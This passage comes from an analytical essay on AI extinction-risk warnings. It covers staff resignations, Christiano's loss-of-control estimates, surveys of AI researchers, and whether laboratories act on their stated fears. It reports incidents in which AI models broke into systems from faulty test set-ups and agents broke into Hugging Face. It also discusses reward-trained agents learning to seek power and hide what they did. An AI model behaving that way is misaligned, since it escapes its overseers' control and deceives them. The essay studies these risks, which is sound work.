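His admission about the plan is more informative than his percentage. Nobody can check a personal probability, but the head of alignment science is in a very good position to know whether a plan exists. He also had a clear reason to keep quiet, because his employer was about to sell shares. Axios reports that many people saw the reply as a blunder, while others saw it as a calculated attempt to make Anthropic's technology seem powerful. A company might well want investors to think its product is powerful, but it is hard to see what it gains by telling them it doesn't know how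 to make the product safe.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said that researchers can nudge AI towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align it. Lichtenberg reports that Marks's colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

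Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected other replies. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, said that Coxon's view was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he would still say so after the stock market listing. The question is reasonable because offering to give up shares in a hypothetical trade costs nothing, whereas Kokotajlo and Coxon made real choices.

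Paddo, writing five days after the resignation, said that nobody senior had called Coxon wrong. The replies Zeteo collected differed mainly in confidence, and even the most reserved expressed worry. That reply came from Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who said he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but called the pace of development terrifying and thought humanity would need luck to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

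The clearer objections came from outside the laboratories. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* quotes Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, who says that the AI break-ins so far "have generally been security incidents" and that better security may be the more attainable place to start. In July, Anthropic attributed three break-ins by its models mainly to faulty test set-ups that had left the models connected to the internet, but after finding a fourth in September, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Both explanations can be true, because a faulty set-up gives a model the opportunity to break in but does not explain why the model takes it.

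In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was sure that runaway self-improvement was only months away. People who work inside a laboratory can evidently be sincere, well informed and wrong about timing. But this is a single, vaguely remembered case, and by 2026 AI was doing much more of the research than in 2023.

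### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, joined the board of its nonprofit parent and the board's safety and security committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He said that neither the industry in general nor OpenAI was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

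He thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years before AI could do all AI research. Recursive self-improvement could then begin. If it overcomes shortages of computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. He expected the result to be superintelligence.

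Developers train AI agents to maximize reward, and an agent trained this way might learn to seek power and hide what it has done because doing so can bring more reward. Christiano wrote that researchers had long thought this possible in theory, and that recent incidents suggested it was more than theoretical. He expected that if someone built superintelligence without much better alignment, people would permanently lose control of it and "most people could die".

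When AI Impacts interviewed Paul Christiano in 2019, he expected problems to appear gradually and developers to fix them along the way. In the new statement, he no longer assumes the slow progress that this reasoning depended on. Developers may have time for such repairs if progress takes ten years, but perhaps not if the same progress takes six months. He also came to think that much less time might be left. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel summarises an earlier interview in which Christiano gave very advanced AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and 40% by 2040. By November 2026, he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down.

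His two risk estimates imply that he expected the danger to grow. The chance of losing control in the second or third year, if the first passes safely, is

1 − 0.85 / 0.96 ≈ 0.115,

which is about 6% a year, compared with 4% in the first.

In a podcast in November, he said that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) suggests that his estimate had more than doubled in ten weeks, which is a more exact change than his words support. He could have said the same about his September estimate of 4%, which is four times as large as 1% but only two and a half times smaller than 10%. He probably had grown more worried, because he also pointed to hundreds of new mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month.

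Christiano also wanted developers to temporarily stop improving their training algorithms because the algorithms could be stolen, a concern separate from misaligned AI. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic and could have taken most of their research on algorithms. If a laboratory raced ahead and then slowed down for safety, a thief could carry on with its methods. He thought fixing this would take months, possibly a year, and admitted few people shared his view.

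Taking a board seat is less obviously a sacrifice than resigning. Christiano wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by behaviour they can verify from outside. Whether someone leaves a laboratory is a poor indicator of how much danger they see. Coxon left because he didn't think the race could be justified from inside, while Christiano joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk. Hubinger, whose estimate of the risk is similar to Christiano's, stayed where he was.

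### Six million views and 169 million

Coxon and Leike both accused their employers of neglecting safety in a race to build more powerful AI, but Coxon's resignation announcement had about 28 times as many views as Leike's. The counts below come from different days, and Sharma's count covers only the first 48 hours.

| Post | Date | Views | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon resigns from Anthropic | September 2026 | 169 million | Osterhout |
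| Hubinger agrees that AI could kill everyone | September 2026 | 42 million | Osterhout |
| Leike resigns from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | Lichtenberg |
| Wang says there is no viable plan | September 2026 | 2 million | Zeteo |
| Thomas says the fear is real | September 2026 | 1 million | Zeteo |
| Sharma resigns from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million | Lichtenberg |
| Wolfe is unsure about literal extinction | September 2026 | 0.5 million | Zeteo |

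The ranking has little to do with how much each writer knew or how much a reader could check. Leike had run the safety team he was describing and made a specific complaint about its resources. Coxon had a more junior job and a shorter stay at Anthropic, and said he had no secrets to reveal. Hubinger's blunt answer had about 80 times as many views as Wolfe's careful one, so people who read only the most popular posts saw a more alarmed version of staff opinion than people who read all the replies.

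Paddo thinks Coxon's post spread because colleagues still working at the companies confirmed it. That may be part of the explanation. The confirmation from Anthropic's own safety staff is also the best reason to take the episode seriously because, unlike a view count, it is evidence. Lichtenberg warns that people can find a claim more plausible simply because they keep seeing it, whether it is true or false.

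### Staff who stay silent

The laboratories employ many thousands of people, and those who posted about Coxon are a tiny and unusual fraction of them. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 are very worried. Each worried researcher has a 5% chance of posting a warning, and each of the others has a 0.1% chance of posting a reassurance. The public would then see, on average,

0.05 × 100 = 5 warnings and 0.001 × 900 = 0.9 reassurances.

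More than five out of six posts would be warnings, even though nine in ten researchers were not very worried. If 900 of the researchers were very worried instead, there would be about 45 warnings and hardly any reassurances, so someone reading the replies could easily confuse the two laboratories. The percentages are invented, but the imbalance is realistic, because a researcher who expects AI to go well has nothing to resign over and little to gain from arguing with a frightened public.

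Some employees may also be worried but say nothing publicly because they are waiting for shares to vest, have signed an agreement like OpenAI's, or think a quiet argument with a manager does more good than a public one. Marks's remark about senior staff and Wang's about her peers are attempts to speak for such people. Both are well placed to know what their colleagues think, but they work on or care about safety, and people tend to hear most from colleagues who share their concerns. An anonymous survey of everyone at a laboratory could test whether worry rises with seniority, as Marks says.

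## Surveys of AI researchers

Seniority makes little difference to how worried published AI researchers are. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field. The anonymous surveys of AI researchers cover people who publish papers, not the staff of one laboratory, so they aren't a direct test of Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees are the most worried.

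Survey organisers can get answers to the same question from hundreds or thousands of researchers whom journalists never interview. But most of the researchers they contact don't reply, and those who do are guessing about AI systems that haven't been built.

### Early polls

Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in 1973. Asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe this poll as a forerunner of their own, which they ran in 2012 and 2013.

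Respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last three columns give the average answers.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Extremely good | Bad or extremely bad | Extremely bad alone |
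|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 17% | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 65% | 28% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 10% | 31% | 19% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 20% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 24% | 31% | 18% |

The bottom row is the source of the often-repeated claim that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad outcome. That figure depends heavily on who replied. Of the 170 replies, 115 came from people at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and people who attend a conference on the risks of AGI are not typical of the field. The most cited authors put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in five and of a good one at 60%, though only 29 of them answered.

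### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run a larger survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with those from 2016. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. In October 2023, it added three more conferences and a journal, offered everyone $50, and got 2,778 replies (15%). The response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher.

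AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom do, requiring machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the answers of 2,704 people who, like Müller and Bostrom's respondents, assumed that such machines would exist and divided 100% among five outcomes.

| Long-run impact on humanity | Median | Mean |
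|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 23% |
| Good on balance | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 5% | 9% |

The mean probabilities add up to 52% for good outcomes and 27% for bad ones. Of all respondents, 68% were optimists in the sense that they thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. But this optimism is a poor guide to how much danger they saw, since 48% of the optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among respondents who thought a bad outcome more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

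The median chance that surveyed researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and it was still 10% in 2023. Their median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys.

### Four ways of asking about extinction

Besides the question about five outcomes, each respondent in 2023 got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
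|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run impact, assuming human-level AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

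Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have publicly given estimates of up to 20%, which is well above three of the survey medians but equal to or only slightly above some of the means. Whether they are more worried than their colleagues therefore depends on whether one uses the median or the mean.

The median is the middle answer once all the answers are in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 50%. The fifth and sixth answers are both 5, so the median is 5%. The mean is

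(0 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 20 + 40 + 50) / 10 = 13.8%.

This is close to the last row of the table, and four of the ten researchers answered 10% or more, which is also consistent with that row. The two most worried researchers account for 90 of the 138 percentage points in the sum of the answers. If the researcher who answered 50% had answered 99%, the mean would rise to 18.7% and the median would stay the same.

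The median shows what a typical researcher thinks, but the mean is better for some decisions. If a government had only these ten advisers and no idea which of them was right, it could give each view equal weight. It should then plan for a risk of 13.8%, the mean, which is nearly three times the median. A newspaper that reports either number alone leaves out the main finding, that the researchers disagree enormously.

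The table also contains two oddities. People asked about loss of control gave higher answers than those asked the general question, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment and so can't be more likely than all the ways together. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to picture. The other oddity is that the mean risk given that human-level AI exists, shown in the first row, is 9%, while the mean overall risk is 16.2%. If only human-level AI could cause such a catastrophe, the first figure should be at least as high as the second. One possible reason for the mismatch is that people tend to spread their percentages over the options they see, which pulls answers towards 20% when there are five options and towards 50% when there are two.

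Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%. Respondents may expect most of the danger to come this century, or they may not have paid much attention to the time span.

None of these figures is an estimate of literal extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, calls this a real limitation in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She included disempowerment to cover any outcome that effectively ends humanity's future. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind, and she thinks the share who meant actual extinction may be low.

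### Larger effects of wording

The wording of a question about timing can change the answer by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The two events are so similar that the 69-year gap is hard to explain as considered opinion. On the question about tasks, people asked to name a year for each given probability expected an even chance in 17 years, while the answers of people asked to name a probability for each given year implied 34 years.

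In a separate study of the general public, Ezra Karger and colleagues found an even larger effect on estimates of extinction risk. College graduates gave probabilities nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Critics of the AI Impacts surveys have suggested that researchers who write 5% might also mean a tiny probability. Grace replies that someone who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that nobody has shown the lower numbers to be more accurate. Both replies are reasonable, but the first addresses only rounding, not whether researchers would still say 5% after seeing examples of rare events.

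Analysts can also misreport what a survey asked. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts on AI, and one of its questions was about slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The institute presented one result as a 23% probability of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025) objected to how it had framed the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match in 2030. An expert who expects 23% of the panel to choose it may be almost certain that rapid progress won't happen. After the criticism, the institute restated the result to match the question, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

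Grace and colleagues list other surveys that asked different questions. A 2022 survey got replies from 327 of 6,323 computational linguists, and 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". One person could agree with both statements and also put the chance of extinction at 5%. But wording doesn't explain every difference between surveys. A 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, with 524 replies out of 2,652, used the same five outcomes as AI Impacts and found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome.

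### Field's survey and reading test

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind such numbers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 replies (about 10%). Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows four of them.

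| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

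The 77% who agreed that researchers should be concerned do not necessarily all think catastrophe is a serious possibility. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. Someone can hold both views, just as a person can think engineers have a duty to worry about bridges collapsing and also think newspapers exaggerate the danger.

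The groups were much further apart on whether the risks are overstated and whether people can simply switch AI off. The safety researchers' averages need caution because they almost certainly come from only seven people. All nine averages are multiples of one-seventh (4.71, for example, is 33/7 rounded).

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, as when the robot in Russell's example, sent to fetch coffee, protects its off switch. 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field mistakenly writes in the summary that only 21% had heard of it. For scalable oversight, which means ways of checking systems more capable than the people checking them, 58% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

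Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but worry could also lead people to read about safety. Some of the links are also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Safety researchers knew somewhat less about standard machine learning than other respondents.

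The reading test did not settle this. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four texts and had them rate the statements before and after reading it. Three were warnings: a short piece by Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's 2000 essay, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's scenario of the near future. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Readers found Russell's piece the most convincing. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change could have been due to chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

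If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect Russell's explanation to change more minds. But the test was too small to show much either way. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. With answers as spread out as those about overstated risks, a simple comparison of two groups would need a difference of roughly

1.96 × 1.19 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.70

points on the five-point scale before it stood out from chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive than this. Still, few people change their view of human extinction by anything like that much in five minutes, and a small real effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

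### Asking researchers about their own field

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AI Impacts for asking researchers to estimate the probability of extinction. It argues that the question treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, hides uncertainty, and leaves no room for people who think about risk in other terms. It also notes that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

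In the summer of 2024, a survey team invited 99,516 researchers with AI papers on a preprint server to take part and analysed 4,260 responses. The team hand-sorted 3,718 free-text answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into categories. The most common were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%), while 3% named existential risk. When asked about AI as a whole, 87% of respondents thought its benefits equalled or outweighed its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

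The 3% is consistent with a median of 5% for extinction. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a 60% chance of mass unemployment may well name jobs as the bigger worry. The figure also depends on how the team drew its categories, which separated existential risk (3.4%) from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together these come to at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, though the total may be a little lower because one answer could fall into several categories.

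The AI Impacts data support O'Donovan and colleagues' point that extinction isn't most researchers' main concern. In 2023, 86% of the respondents AI Impacts asked about various dangers said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Most respondents also called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. The complaint that the AI Impacts surveys hide uncertainty is less fair, because 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, which a question about one main worry can't reveal. Similarly, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists that O'Donovan and colleagues consider more robust.

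They also praise a survey on the state of the field, answered by 475 members of the AAAI, the scientific society whose 2009 panel had played down fears about advanced AI. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Asked to choose, 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Neither result shows whether respondents expected AGI to turn out well. Field's respondents also doubted existing methods. Only 27% thought these could produce AGI, though safety researchers were more inclined to think so. Progress since then has supported the safety researchers' view, but companies have added new training methods as well as scale, so it doesn't clearly show whether either survey's respondents were right.

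### People who did not reply

About 85% of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 didn't answer. If worried people were keener to take part, the results would exaggerate the field's concern, and the bias wouldn't need to be large. In the question about five outcomes, 58% of respondents put an extremely bad one at 5% or more. Let *x* be the share of non-respondents who would have said the same. The median for everyone invited drops below 5% if

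0.15 × 0.58 + 0.85 × *x* < 0.50,

which means *x* below about 0.49. A difference of some ten percentage points between those who replied and those who didn't would be enough. In that case, though, nearly half the field would still see at least a 5% risk, so the exact median is much more fragile than the finding that concern is widespread.

Grace gives several reasons to think non-response bias is small. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Her team also looked up a sample of non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common, but the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia.

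Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Fear of such machines is unlikely to have motivated them to spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire, yet their median was also 5%. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9%. This may mean that the risk looks larger on closer study, or that worried people think about it more.

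Grace also argues that her survey is sounder than O'Donovan and colleagues', citing a response rate of 15% against 4%. That comparison is a little unfair, because her 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question, while the 4% counts only the responses that O'Donovan and colleagues used in their analysis. They report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Comparing completed questionnaires still gives AI Impacts, Grace's survey, the higher rate, at about 14% against 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents may not be typical.

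### Forecasting skill and the age of the answers

Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that their respondents contradict one another too much for many of them to be right. The researchers' record on easier questions is mixed. Of 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected 15 to take longer than people had thought in 2016. Progress in mathematics, however, has been faster than expected. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but in November 2026 an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. The survey required the machine to work without further human input, and a mathematician had guided this one, but that difference is unlikely to explain a 20-year error.

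Superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, give much lower numbers. Karger's team asked 88 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts in the same study. However, most tournament questions have answers within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting events like this one.

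Grace replies that governments bet on the future of AI whether or not they ask anyone, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She also says the survey was worth doing to test a common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Respondents don't need to be good forecasters for this, because the question is what they believe. I think this is her strongest defence. It supports using the surveys as evidence of opinion, but gives much less support to quoting 5% as the actual risk.

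The opinions are also old, since the 2023 respondents answered before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before AI did a large share of the laboratories' own research. At the time, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% said faster progress would. Paul Christiano is more worried now, but researchers who are surprised by how fast AI improves don't necessarily become more afraid of it. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out and the forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years closer, yet the mean chance that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

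AI Impacts put nearly the same questions to researchers again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace was still describing the results as coming soon.

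## Whether companies act on what their leaders say

The head of a laboratory who says AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction still has to decide what to train next, how much to spend on safety and which laws to support, whereas a researcher who gives the same answer in a survey doesn't have to act on it. The laboratory's decisions can cost it money, so they are better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than interviews are. They are still imperfect evidence, because a company may also be careful for ordinary business reasons.

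### Three explanations for the warnings

Laboratory leaders may warn about extinction because they believe it could happen. If so, we would expect them to have given similar warnings before they had anything to sell, and we would expect their companies to sometimes accept losses to reduce the danger. They wouldn't necessarily stop building AI, since a person can fear a technology and still think it is safer in their own hands. This makes the explanation hard to refute, because a cynical leader could train the same models as a sincere one.

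Many critics think leaders warn about AI to advertise it. They argue that saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which attracts investors. If advertising were the only motive, everyone who sells AI would have a reason to give such warnings, and the warnings would become more forceful whenever companies needed money. Leaders would also emphasize their systems' capabilities and avoid admitting that they might not be able to control them.

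Other critics suspect that large laboratories want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If so, their leaders would probably ask for licences and compulsory audits, welcome them when a legislature proposes them, and object mainly to rules that exempt small companies.

One person can have all of these motives. A chief executive might fear extinction, notice that saying so helps with recruiting, and prefer laws that happen to suit the company.

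### Who gave the warnings

Most leaders of the largest technology companies have played down the danger of extinction from AI, although they would have had reason to stress it if it helped sell AI. Obsolete's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, collects their remarks up to December 2024. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was "overhyped". Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, has profited enormously from AI, told *The New Yorker* that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

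Warnings about extinction came most often from people who ran specialised laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But Sundar Pichai also said in April 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, called AI an existential risk, but he meant that many people could be harmed or killed, and he was thinking mainly of misuse.

This pattern counts against the idea that the whole industry uses fear as marketing, but it doesn't rule out that specialised laboratories do. Such a laboratory may gain more from these warnings than Microsoft does, because it has to attract researchers who care about safety and investors willing to bet on a single technology, whereas Microsoft sells software to businesses that want it to be dependable and predictable.

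Leaders' statements have changed over time in ways that are harder to explain as advertising. In January 2023 Sam Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". When senators asked him a similar question under oath that May, he didn't mention extinction, and by November he was saying, "I think it's going to be great." Dario Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 10–25% in October 2023. In November 2024 he told an interviewer that he had never liked the term p(doom) and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". Their companies were raising more and more money during this period, so if fear attracted investors, both men had reason to keep up the warnings.

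Obsolete links Altman's change of tone to his growing influence and the prospect of OpenAI making a profit. That is plausible, though he may also have become less worried as he watched the technology develop. Either way, readers should treat a leader's reassurance as carefully as a warning. Amodei's 2024 remark would have been a poor guide to what he wrote in September 2026.

### What OpenAI supported and opposed

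In his 2023 testimony to the Senate, Altman urged lawmakers to create federal licences for powerful AI and require external audits. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected for its index of AI companies' safety practices. A licence is a form of government approval, so Altman reversed himself on licensing. His earlier support for audits is consistent with opposing government approval, because an auditor may only report problems, without a regulator's power to stop a release.

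He had given signs of this earlier. In 2023 he threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union if the AI rules there became too onerous, then quickly withdrew the threat. Days before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him that November, he said that existing models were fine and that heavy regulation was probably unnecessary "even for the next couple of generations". He had always distinguished existing models from future ones, which is reasonable, but the distinction also allows a company to support strict rules for as long as they apply only to models it hasn't built yet.

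A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, tested such promises. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make these rules. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

The bill covered new models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened OpenAI and spared most of its small competitors. It would not have helped a company that wanted audits to keep out small rivals. OpenAI's opposition is also hard to reconcile with the explanation that its leaders believe what they say, although a sincere leader could prefer one national law to fifty state ones. Altman's testimony the following year weakened that defence, because he argued against approval by the federal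 government.

OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it treated the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic, and that nobody should deploy such systems "without being able to robustly align and control them". This commitment restricts deployment but not training or use inside the company, and OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether its control was robust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. The companies deserve credit for this, but the arrangement is voluntary, and without a legal requirement they can end it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

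### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise than OpenAI. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, that policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safety measures in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment applied whatever its rivals did.

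On 24 February 2026 the company removed the commitment. According to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), it said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that it had hoped for. Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy provides for regular risk reports, outside reviews of those reports and recommendations for the whole industry. It also has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

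The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called this the removal of "a core safety commitment". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has long thought that Anthropic gives too little attention to the harm present systems do, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The timing fits her criticism, because Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause as dangerous models were getting close. Such a promise is good publicity and requires no sacrifice while those models are years away, but keeping it requires a large sacrifice once they are close.

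The belief explanation can also account for the decision if Anthropic's leaders had concluded that pausing alone would achieve nothing. One would then expect them to look for a way to pause together with others. In June the company called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, and Amodei's September essay went further. Making these statements was a much smaller sacrifice than pausing would have been, but a company that invoked safety only for appearances would have had little reason to make them.

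Anthropic also made an expensive decision that same February when it refused to give the US government blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but appeal judges upheld the designation in September. The company has since told investors that the dispute could cost it customers however the case ends.

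The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic will lose business to keep some of its limits. It is weaker evidence that the company's leaders take the risk of extinction seriously, because someone could object to mass surveillance without worrying about extinction. The refusal also won Anthropic some admirers, but publicity probably wasn't the motive.

The company had released four more versions of the policy, 3.1 to 3.4, by July 2026. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but outsiders have trouble holding a company to a threshold it can redefine between risk reports.

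### Why a securities filing differs from an essay

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document that a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the American public. An S-1 has to describe anything that could seriously hurt the investment. If it leaves out an important fact and the share price falls, buyers can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Amodei therefore could not safely leave most of the risks out of the S-1, as he had deliberately done in *Machines of Loving Grace*.

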